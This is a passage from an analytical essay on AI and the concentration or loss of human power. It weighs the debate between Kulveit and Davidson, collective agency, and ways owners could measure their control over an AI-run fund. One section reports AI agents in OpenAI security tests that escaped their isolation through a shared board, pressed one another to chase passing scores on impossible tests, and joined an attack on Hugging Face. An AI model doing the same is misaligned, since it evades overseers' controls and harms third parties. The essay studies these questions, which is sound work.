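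METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November 2026 that the company was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. He adds that Anthropic redacted a lot of the report, making it harder for others to check. On this evidence, Anthropic resembles the freight company after it has replaced many of its clerks and a few of its managers.

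### Blame in groups of people and AI

Philosophers call an organization made up of both people and AI agents a mixed group. (The AI agents are part of the group but not members of it, since a member is defined as a person.) In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox argues that such a group can escape blame in a way that an ordinary company can't.

Storrs-Fox starts from the idea that an agent deserves blame only if it has some grasp of moral matters. A dog that dirties the carpet, for example, is not to blame. A company of people can grasp moral matters through its members, who might realize that they have cut too many corners and hire better safety inspectors. He cites many recent authors who think that AI systems, at least current and near-future ones, have no such grasp. A group of humans and AI systems still has it through its human members. But he thinks a group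 is to blame for a particular action only if it could apply its moral grasp to that action, which requires humans to play an appropriate part in bringing the action about.

Suppose AI systems plan, approve and carry out the depot's closure, and the company's only human employees work in payroll. The payroll staff may see that the closure is cruel, but nobody consults them. By Storrs-Fox's standard, the company would not be to blame. He leaves open which roles humans must fill for a company to be blameworthy, but a director who signs closure orders without reading them probably would not be enough.

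One could instead blame the human employees as a group. Storrs-Fox answers that they may not be a group agent. A company's left-handed employees have no goals or actions of their own as a group, and that wouldn't change if AI systems replaced all the right-handed ones. This makes it harder to say that the humans left in a mostly automated company hold its power, but they still might, since people can hold a power jointly without being a group agent. For example, if the payroll staff could stop the closure by refusing to process a payment, they would have some power over it.

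Storrs-Fox thinks there will often be reason to require AI agents to act, as far as possible, only as members of mixed groups, so that the group can answer for what they do. This seems a good rule for accountability, but it wouldn't settle who had the power, because a company can close the depot just as effectively when its humans play no suitable part in closing it.

The philosopher Kendy Hess is more interested in an organization's structure than in who fills it. In *The Free Will of Corporations (and Other Collectives)* (2014), she answers the objection that companies are puppets of outside forces by arguing that a company can act freely if it acts from its own commitments and responds to reasons in its own way. The agenda for an Oxford workshop, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, lists a keynote by Hess called "Humans in the Noose: Organizational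 Structure as AI Technology". The title plays on "humans in the loop", the usual phrase for people who supervise automated systems. It also treats organizational structure as a kind of AI technology, which is close to List's suggestion that a company is an artificial intelligence that runs on people.

If an organization's power depends on its structure, replacing the freight company's staff with AI might strengthen the case that the company itself holds power. The officials Lipsky studied constantly adapted the rules they worked under. AI clerks that applied the closure policy exactly would leave less to individual discretion, so the policy would have more influence over what happens. The case is still weak in one respect, because somebody may be able to rewrite the policy in an afternoon.

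### The agents' message board

In July 2026, many AI agents organized themselves without being asked to during OpenAI cybersecurity tests in which each agent was meant to work in isolation. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared board. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents worked together. Its counts are rough because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and often found those agents unreliable.

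One agent became an important coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Other coordinators became more active during the attack. Some agents worked as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and pressing them to risk failing their own tests for the benefit of the others.

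The agents also developed rules. One agent could be the owner of a shared file, and others could post HOLD to make everyone wait or VETO to stop a plan. Once a shared file disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to do that. It considered what a colleague had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The owner later returned, thanked it for taking over and said it would hold off on making changes itself. The rules worked less well when another agent gave its colleagues about 40 seconds to veto a riskier proposal and went ahead when nobody answered.

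No one designed these conventions in advance. The first agent to set up a mailbox for replies never got any mail. About five hours later a second agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and others copied it. *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (Bülbül, 2026) proposes the term "artificial social fact" for patterns that arise between AI agents, don't reduce to the behaviour of any one of them, and then shape what others do. Bülbül cites a 2025 experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, in which language models that interacted repeatedly came to share names for things and, as a population, developed biases that no single model had at the start. He warns against concluding that AI agents have a society. Such a pattern also needn't have any power of its own, just as English has no power over its speakers.

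Shared habits alone wouldn't make the agents a group agent. They also had a shared store of findings that worked somewhat like beliefs, and many had the same goal of getting a passing score on a test they couldn't pass honestly. But strikers also share a goal, and List doesn't count them as a group agent. The agents seem to have lacked a way to settle what the group as a whole believed or had decided. If two of them posted conflicting plans, nothing determined which plan was the group's, and some agents overwrote each other's work.

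Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, also doesn't call the agents a corporate agent, but he thinks they created something more than a crowd. He separates the message board, which only stored messages, from "the Board", the social order that grew up around it. The Board emerged without a founding decision, gave agents different roles, and continued as agents came and went. It had authority over them in the sense that they treated its demands as reasons to act. One agent promised to risk its own test, and its recorded reasoning included the words "We should obey collective". It then asked for a delay, but decided to keep its promise when another agent reminded it. Grinbaum doesn't assume that such records reliably show what caused the behaviour.

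He compares the Board to queues and markets, which exist only through individuals but still constrain them. The Board was more organized than a queue, which has no coordinators or vetoes. But he notes that it had porous boundaries and no unified procedure for making decisions, which is a good reason to deny that it was a group agent.

The evidence on whether the Board could survive the loss of its agents is mixed. The agent that started the Board passed its work to a successor, and a later wave of agents took up an earlier practice of signing messages to prove who had sent them. But many agents stopped running around 12 July, including all of the attack's central coordinators that investigators had identified, and work on the attack then fell sharply, partly because of a shortage of useful results. A company that loses its managers normally has a procedure for appointing new ones.

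*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) compares the agents to people who improvise shared conventions in a disaster. It contrasts these agents with those on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where most never returned to their own discussions, according to one large analysis. The comparison with people in a disaster seems apt. Strangers who form a line to pass sandbags can hold back a flood that none of them could hold back alone, but the line isn't another agent in addition to the people in it.

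AI organizations that people design may come closer to being group agents. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes organizations trained on collective rewards, in which specialists do the work, verifiers criticize it and monitors report incidents. These agents also developed conventions. During training, they went from giving about 0.5 thumbs-up reactions per run to about 8, often just to show that they had read a message. Separate agents that check the work give an organization a way to reject its own mistakes, which OpenAI's agents mostly lacked. But developers choose what such an organization gets rewarded for, so its goals may really be the developers' goals.

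Wijk and colleagues think that OpenAI's agents reached milestones together that an agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, even over a very long run. An individualist who accepts that AI agents can hold power can say the agents held this power jointly. An individualist who rejects that idea will point to the people at OpenAI, who had started the tests and could end them. But nobody at OpenAI had directed the attack. In Morriss's terms, the people there had the ability to stop it, but arguably not the ableness until they knew it was happening.

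## Whether AI disempowerment is human power concentration

People at OpenAI could at least end the tests in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. If AI systems did most of the work in most organizations, it would be much harder to say who could stop them. One possible result is human power concentration, in which a few people hold most power and other people lose theirs. Another is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation, although nobody seizes power. In the extreme form of gradual disempowerment, no human is in charge.

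### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Suppose the town with the depot raises $10 million a year in taxes, $8 million of it from residents' wages. The council has a selfish reason to pay for a good school and a clinic, because educated and healthy residents earn more. Then AI replaces most of the workers, and taxes on the freight company's profits supply $9 million of the $10 million. The council can now neglect the school without losing much revenue, but it risks losing most of its revenue if it annoys the company.

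Residents can still vote and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues expect these explicit controls to weaken too. A company that keeps human dispatchers when its rivals don't will have higher costs and may lose customers. A company that replaces them can spend some of the savings on lobbying the council and advertising automation's benefits. So people who try to protect their jobs through politics may find that lobbying and advertising have already influenced the politicians and voters. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen, and Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control could be effectively irreversible.

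*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like this assume that people never challenge the AI systems. This is a fair objection, since the residents could tax the company's self-driving trucks while they still have influence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes one way they might lose the ability to object. An institution bypasses people because they are slow, they get out of practice, and bypassing them next time looks even more reasonable. They keep their votes and formal authority but eventually no longer know enough to contest a decision. This hypothesis about the future is plausible, but no one has measured the effect.

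### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson, who studies how people could use AI to seize power, accepts many of these points but disputes the conclusion. He thinks the likely result is a few very powerful people, unless AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers or users want it to have.

He starts with money. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers get $60 and owners of capital get $40. AI then raises output to $1,000 and wages fall to zero. The owners, who are human, get the whole $1,000. Most people may have lost everything, but humans as a group still receive all the income. The owners don't even need to be good at investing, because AI can do it for them.

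AI systems might earn wages of their own. But copying an AI is cheap, so competition could push its wage down to the cost of the computers it runs on, leaving it nothing to save. If AI systems did earn more than that, governments could take more than half of it in tax and give the money to people.

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, answered that owners keep their property only if the state protects it. Davidson replied that this is already true today. One of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. That seems right, but it shows how vulnerable most people would be, which is just as consistent with human power concentration.

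Davidson made a similar argument about culture. AI may produce most films and articles, but people with money will decide what sells. Some people will fall for harmful products, and others will see how badly those people are doing and avoid the products. Kulveit objected that culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it also influences demand. He noted that social media accounts run by people with almost no money can affect what billionaires think. Kulveit's argument seems stronger here, although Davidson could fairly reply that people would still own the AI systems that produce the culture.

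Davidson agrees that a state that doesn't need its citizens' work has less reason to look after them. But officials would keep their formal powers, and he asks how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose theirs. They would have AI advisers to warn them and would be few enough to reach an agreement.

Davidson guesses that all humans being disempowered even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He doesn't derive this ratio, so it mostly reflects how unconvincing he finds the mechanisms for such disempowerment.

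He adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. If the systems were helpful enough, people could set millions of them to work on alignment, and they would improve one another. If the systems sabotaged that work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

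### The best opposing case Davidson could find

Davidson then tried to build the most convincing version of gradual disempowerment. He imagined about twenty leading AI developers in several rival blocs and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models. In his scenario, the AI systems divert part of what they produce to ends that people don't value, but they don't try to seize control.

Suppose one owner refuses to use such AI systems and produces 1 unit of wealth, which she keeps. Her neighbour uses them to produce 1,000 units, and the systems divert 99% of it, leaving him with 10 units, ten times what she has. But together they control only 11 of the 1,001 units produced, or about 1%. Each person who uses the systems becomes richer relative to their neighbours, while humanity's share of the total shrinks.

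In Davidson's story, people excuse their choices by deciding that the AI systems deserve their share or that the distant future doesn't matter. They prefer AI products that don't remind them of what they are losing, and developers stop selling the ones that do. The people who worry about this use less AI, so they own less and less.

The leaders fail to stop it partly because there are hundreds of them, and they expect to stay alive and comfortable. They also can't trust each other's promises. To check that another country's AI will keep an agreement, one country's AI would have to inspect how the other was trained, and neither government will allow that.

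Davidson found this coherent and more convincing than he had expected, though it still relies on misaligned AI. He also considered a version in which developers know how to make AI truthful but sell flattering AI because customers prefer it, until even the developers believe what it tells them. He thought this less likely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and the developers' own employees would want honest answers.

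### Leaders who serve the institution

Kulveit's main answer is that a few dozen people don't really control a state or a large corporation. He thinks the person nominally in charge is often closer to a servant of the institution.

He asks whom a government's AI systems would obey. If they serve the state in general, politicians may approve whatever the systems recommend, leaving no human with much real power. If they serve a particular president, the country has become a personal dictatorship, which other parts of the state and many citizens would resist. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect politicians to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, so that people are sovereign mostly in name.

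Davidson asked in return why the people in office wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people.

A minister may not be allowed to change an AI's goals. Suppose a minister tells a tax office's AI to spare a friend's company, and the AI applies the law anyway, as one of Weber's officials should. The minister has no power over the company's taxes, but the legislature can still amend the law, so some people have power over what the AI collects. Kulveit's description would fit better if the legislators had only the AI to tell them what the amendment would do.

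### Kings and aristocrats

Kulveit compares future leaders to the British king. The country's tax office, HM Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected customs duties in the 13th century. At that time, the king had a large say in what they charged and could spend the money. The office still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how much it collects or how the money is spent.

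A critic of this example replied that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed in 1649, James II lost his throne in 1688, and Louis XVI of France was executed in 1793. Later monarchs gave up their remaining powers without a fight because they knew what had happened to these kings. On this reading, the example resembles AI systems conquering some countries and the rest surrendering, which isn't gradual disempowerment. Another participant thought the reason for having kings had also changed. Medieval lords needed somebody to settle their disputes, and they had less use for a king who could rule without them.

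The critic is right about how kings lost power, but Kulveit can still use the example to show that someone can hold power formally without really having it. A bill needs the monarch's assent to become law, and no British monarch has refused it since 1708. But other people gained the power that kings lost, which is a larger problem for Kulveit. Parliament now sets the taxes, and ministers spend the money. So the example does not show that power can pass out of human hands altogether.

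David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, gave a less violent example in an interview with Rob Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and often knew the new entrepreneurs personally. Yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth, and Duvenaud believes they even ended up slightly poorer. This is good evidence that rich and well-informed people can fail to protect their position. But Davidson's capitalists, unlike the aristocrats, would own the new source of wealth, and the gains in England also went to other people.

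### Where the dispute turns on reduction

Davidson asks how the people who control an institution would lose power. Kulveit thinks the institution has interests of its own and asks why it would keep serving those people. This is the disagreement between reductive and non-reductive accounts, but they also disagree about matters that neither account could settle.

| Question | Davidson | Kulveit and his co-authors | Does it turn on reduction? |
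|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs a state or a big company? | The people in control of it | Often nobody, since its leaders serve it | Yes |
| Whose aims will its AI systems have? | Those of the people in control | Those of the institution | Partly |
| Can leaders resist competition? | Probably, because there are few of them | Often not, because rivals who give in will overtake them | No |
| Will AI become well aligned? | Probably, unless it is badly misaligned from the start | Perhaps not, because safer AI may perform worse and sell less | No |

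Kulveit and Davidson disagree about alignment partly because "aligned" can mean different things. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicting wishes tolerably well. He accepts that it wouldn't happen if "aligned" meant doing what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. But Davidson worries much less about gradual disempowerment even on the weaker definition, so they also disagree about how likely it is with AI of that kind.

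Accepting a reductive account doesn't commit anyone to Davidson's forecast. An individualist who thinks that single agents of any kind can hold power may also expect AI systems to end up with all of it. Someone who thinks that companies hold power in their own right can still agree with Davidson that a handful of people will always be able to rewrite a company's goals.

The question of reduction matters most when an institution seems to resist everyone who leads it. Suppose four successive ministers try to shrink a ministry, but its budget grows under each of them. An individualist can usually explain this by saying that permanent officials protected their jobs. If AI systems have replaced those officials, the individualist has the same difficulty as with the all-AI board, and it becomes more natural to say that the ministry itself prevailed.

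### Human or AI holders

Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* is mainly about a future in which a small number of people make all the important decisions. She thinks they could gain this power by using AI to seize institutions, by becoming rich enough to bypass them, or because most people can no longer tell what is happening. These routes reinforce one another. Until now, large projects have needed many willing workers (she notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak), but a small group with enough AI systems wouldn't have to persuade people to work for it.

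Rose Hadshar has also sorted the possible outcomes by who ends up with the power and by whether anyone sought it. The examples in the table are invented.

| | People end up with the power | AI systems end up with the power |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody sought it | A general uses military robots to overthrow the government | AI systems seize the power grid and dictate terms |
| It emerged without a plan | Wages vanish and a few owners of AI companies become richer than most states | Companies and governments hand over decisions one at a time until people can't take them back |

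She treats both distinctions as matters of degree. She also thinks that whether anyone sought power matters more than how quickly it shifted, because a coup can take years and an unplanned change can be quick. If AI systems take over, millions of them might share power, so it may not be concentrated.

Davidson thinks that without misaligned AI, an unplanned loss of power by most people would leave that power with other people. Kulveit's position is harder to place in the table, because a state that no person directs doesn't belong in either column. A non-reductive account would need a third column for organizations.

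*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration of power doesn't by itself establish permanent disempowerment, because one must also explain why the available ways of correcting it fail. The same is true when AI systems hold the power. A council that has given an AI system control of its budget for three years has lost much less than one that can no longer take that control back.

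### Whether AI's gain is people's loss

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales considers AI systems that actively seize power rather than gradual disempowerment. But his main point, that AI gaining power doesn't necessarily mean people lose it, applies to both.

One party can gain the capacity to do things without another losing it. A researcher who cures a cancer becomes rich and can do more, and so can her patients. Illegitimate power over someone, however, always has a victim. The usual argument that AI will seek power concerns money, technology and other things that help the AI do what it wants. Showing that people will lose out therefore requires a further argument, for instance that the AI will take land they need.

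Bales separates three kinds of loss:

- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation:** people lose the capacity to build good lives for themselves.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses its influence over how civilization develops.

People might live very well even if humanity were largely disenfranchised. This could happen if people kept the Earth while AI systems built a civilization across the rest of the galaxy.

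Bales also doubts that strong AI would have much reason to dominate people. A weak system couldn't dominate them, and a very strong one might have no use for human labour and nothing to fear from human resistance. Even a system in between might do better by trading with people than by forcing them. He concludes that the case for the most radical kinds of disempowerment depends on strong claims about AI, such as that its goals have no natural limit, and that the arguments for these claims are still speculative.

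Bales's categories show why Davidson and Kulveit can describe nearly the same future so differently. Suppose ten people own every AI company and the baker lives comfortably on a payment from them. She isn't incapacitated. Humanity isn't disenfranchised either, because he counts even the whims of a single dictator as human influence. But the baker has no more say than she would if AI systems ran everything.

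### Owners who do not decide

Davidson's ten owners might not have much say either. Duvenaud imagines a few people who own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's but don't produce anything or decide what happens in it. He told Wiblin it would be very scary to be such a "useless head of state".

Duvenaud expects this to go well at first, because almost everything would be cheap. The danger comes when land or energy runs short. A family might own an acre that could otherwise power millions of digital minds, and the government might start to see the family's claim as "criminally decadent". He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't keep collecting a small rent forever.

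Ordinary shareholders own companies they don't direct and still get their dividends, which supports Davidson's view. But courts run by people enforce shareholders' rights, and companies that want to sell more shares have a reason to treat existing owners well. If AI-run companies no longer needed anyone's savings, they would lose that reason. Kulveit and colleagues predict a similar loss of protection for citizens whose work nobody needs.

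Duvenaud's account of politics fits human power concentration better than he may intend. He expects people without jobs to have a lot of time to protest, and governments to restrict their freedom in response, since governments would no longer need them to travel to work. Such a government would be taking power from its citizens, and some people would still hold that power unless the government's leaders had also lost control.

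### An AI that steers the person it obeys

An AI system could obey its owners completely and still have power over them. Suppose three people own an investment fund that an AI system manages. They tell it to earn as much as it can without doing anything they would be ashamed of.

The system has to decide what would shame the owners. They say yes if it asks, "Should we avoid tobacco companies?" but no if it asks, "Should we give up $3 million a year to avoid a legal product?" They have no settled view, so their answer depends on how the system words the question. If it has learned that some instructions are easier to carry out than others, it may start asking the questions that produce them. The owners would still get what they asked for every time. To prevent this, the system would have to go beyond obedience and care about what the owners would want after careful thought.

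Human advisers do this too, as the analyst did when he chose how to divide the depots' costs. The owners could protect themselves by asking a second adviser. If the system steers them by accident, it influences them but has no power in Gilabert's sense. The argument therefore shows only that a record of perfect obedience can't prove that the owners are in control, not that obedient AI will rule them.

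Hadshar imagines a case where people direct the AI systems. A company called Apex has three of the nine seats on a council that oversees American AI development, and also supplies the council's AI advisers. The advisers draft proposals and assess risks in ways that quietly favour Apex. This is human power concentration as long as Apex's executives direct the advisers. But if the executives rely on the same advisers to tell them what is good for Apex, it becomes doubtful whether the executives are directing the advisers or the advisers are directing them.

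People may accept some disempowerment because relying on AI works. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI working alone. If such teams win business while producing work that departs from their human members' values, human values could lose influence even though a person approves everything. The paper also notes that deferring to an AI isn't always a loss of power, since a driver who follows a navigation app still chooses where to go.

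### A fund that makes 1,000 decisions a year

The AI system makes 1,000 investment decisions a year for the fund. The owners review 20 of them (2%) and reverse 2 (0.2%), but they may control a larger share of the decisions than either percentage.

But the owners may reverse so few decisions because the system nearly always does what they want, just as a chief executive seldom corrects an excellent assistant. Or they may approve things they don't understand, like the thoughtless "approvers" described in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. The number of reversals is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which is happening.

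If the owners choose the 20 decisions at random, they can at least estimate how often they disagree with the system. They reversed 10% of those they saw, and at that rate they would have reversed 98 of the 980 they didn't see. But because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 32%. If the owners instead review the 20 largest decisions, which might involve most of the money, they have much more control than the count suggests. If the AI picks the 20, the owners can't use them to estimate how often they would disagree with the rest.

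In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux recommends tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how much authority the AI has. He also worries about agenda control, in which AI removes options before anyone sees them. Tracking the number of decisions people review would help detect this. If the owners reviewed 200 decisions and reversed 20 five years ago, and now review 20 and reverse 2, their reversal rate is the same but they see a tenth as many decisions.

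Several other facts would say more about who holds the power:

| Fact | Evidence that the owners hold power | Evidence that they don't |
|---|---|---|
| When they review a decision | Before the money moves | After it is too late to undo |
| Where their information comes from | An analyst who works only for them | Reports that the AI writes |
| Who sets the options | The owners can add their own | They choose from the AI's list |
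| What a new instruction does | It changes the decisions they don't review | It changes only the ones they do |
| What it costs to replace the AI | A week's work | Most of the fund's value |
| Who can change the AI's goals | The owners | Only its supplier, or nobody |

The effect of a new instruction is probably the most useful of these. The owners could tell the fund in January not to buy tobacco companies, then check in June whether it has bought any. If it hasn't, they have some power over all 1,000 decisions, including the 980 they never looked at.

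The fund's three owners may also be able to close it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that the human owner of a company run by AI might take all its assets as dividends and wind it up. If the owners could do this whenever they chose, they would have power over whether the fund exists, and the AI would have a reason to keep them satisfied. They might still have little power over which companies the fund buys, just as someone who can sell a newspaper can't necessarily decide what it prints.

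If the owners are not in control, the replacement and rules tests can help show who or what is. Suppose the fund replaces its AI with another supplier's model and its investments change completely, although the owners and written rules stay the same. That would suggest that the AI or its supplier was in control, and Lazar's test, which asks who effectively controls a system, could help show which. Suppose instead that the investments stay the same under new owners and a new model, and change only when the fund's rules are amended. Then whoever can amend the rules has power over the investments. If nobody can, the fund itself is a serious candidate for holding that power, provided that it does more than apply a fixed formula.
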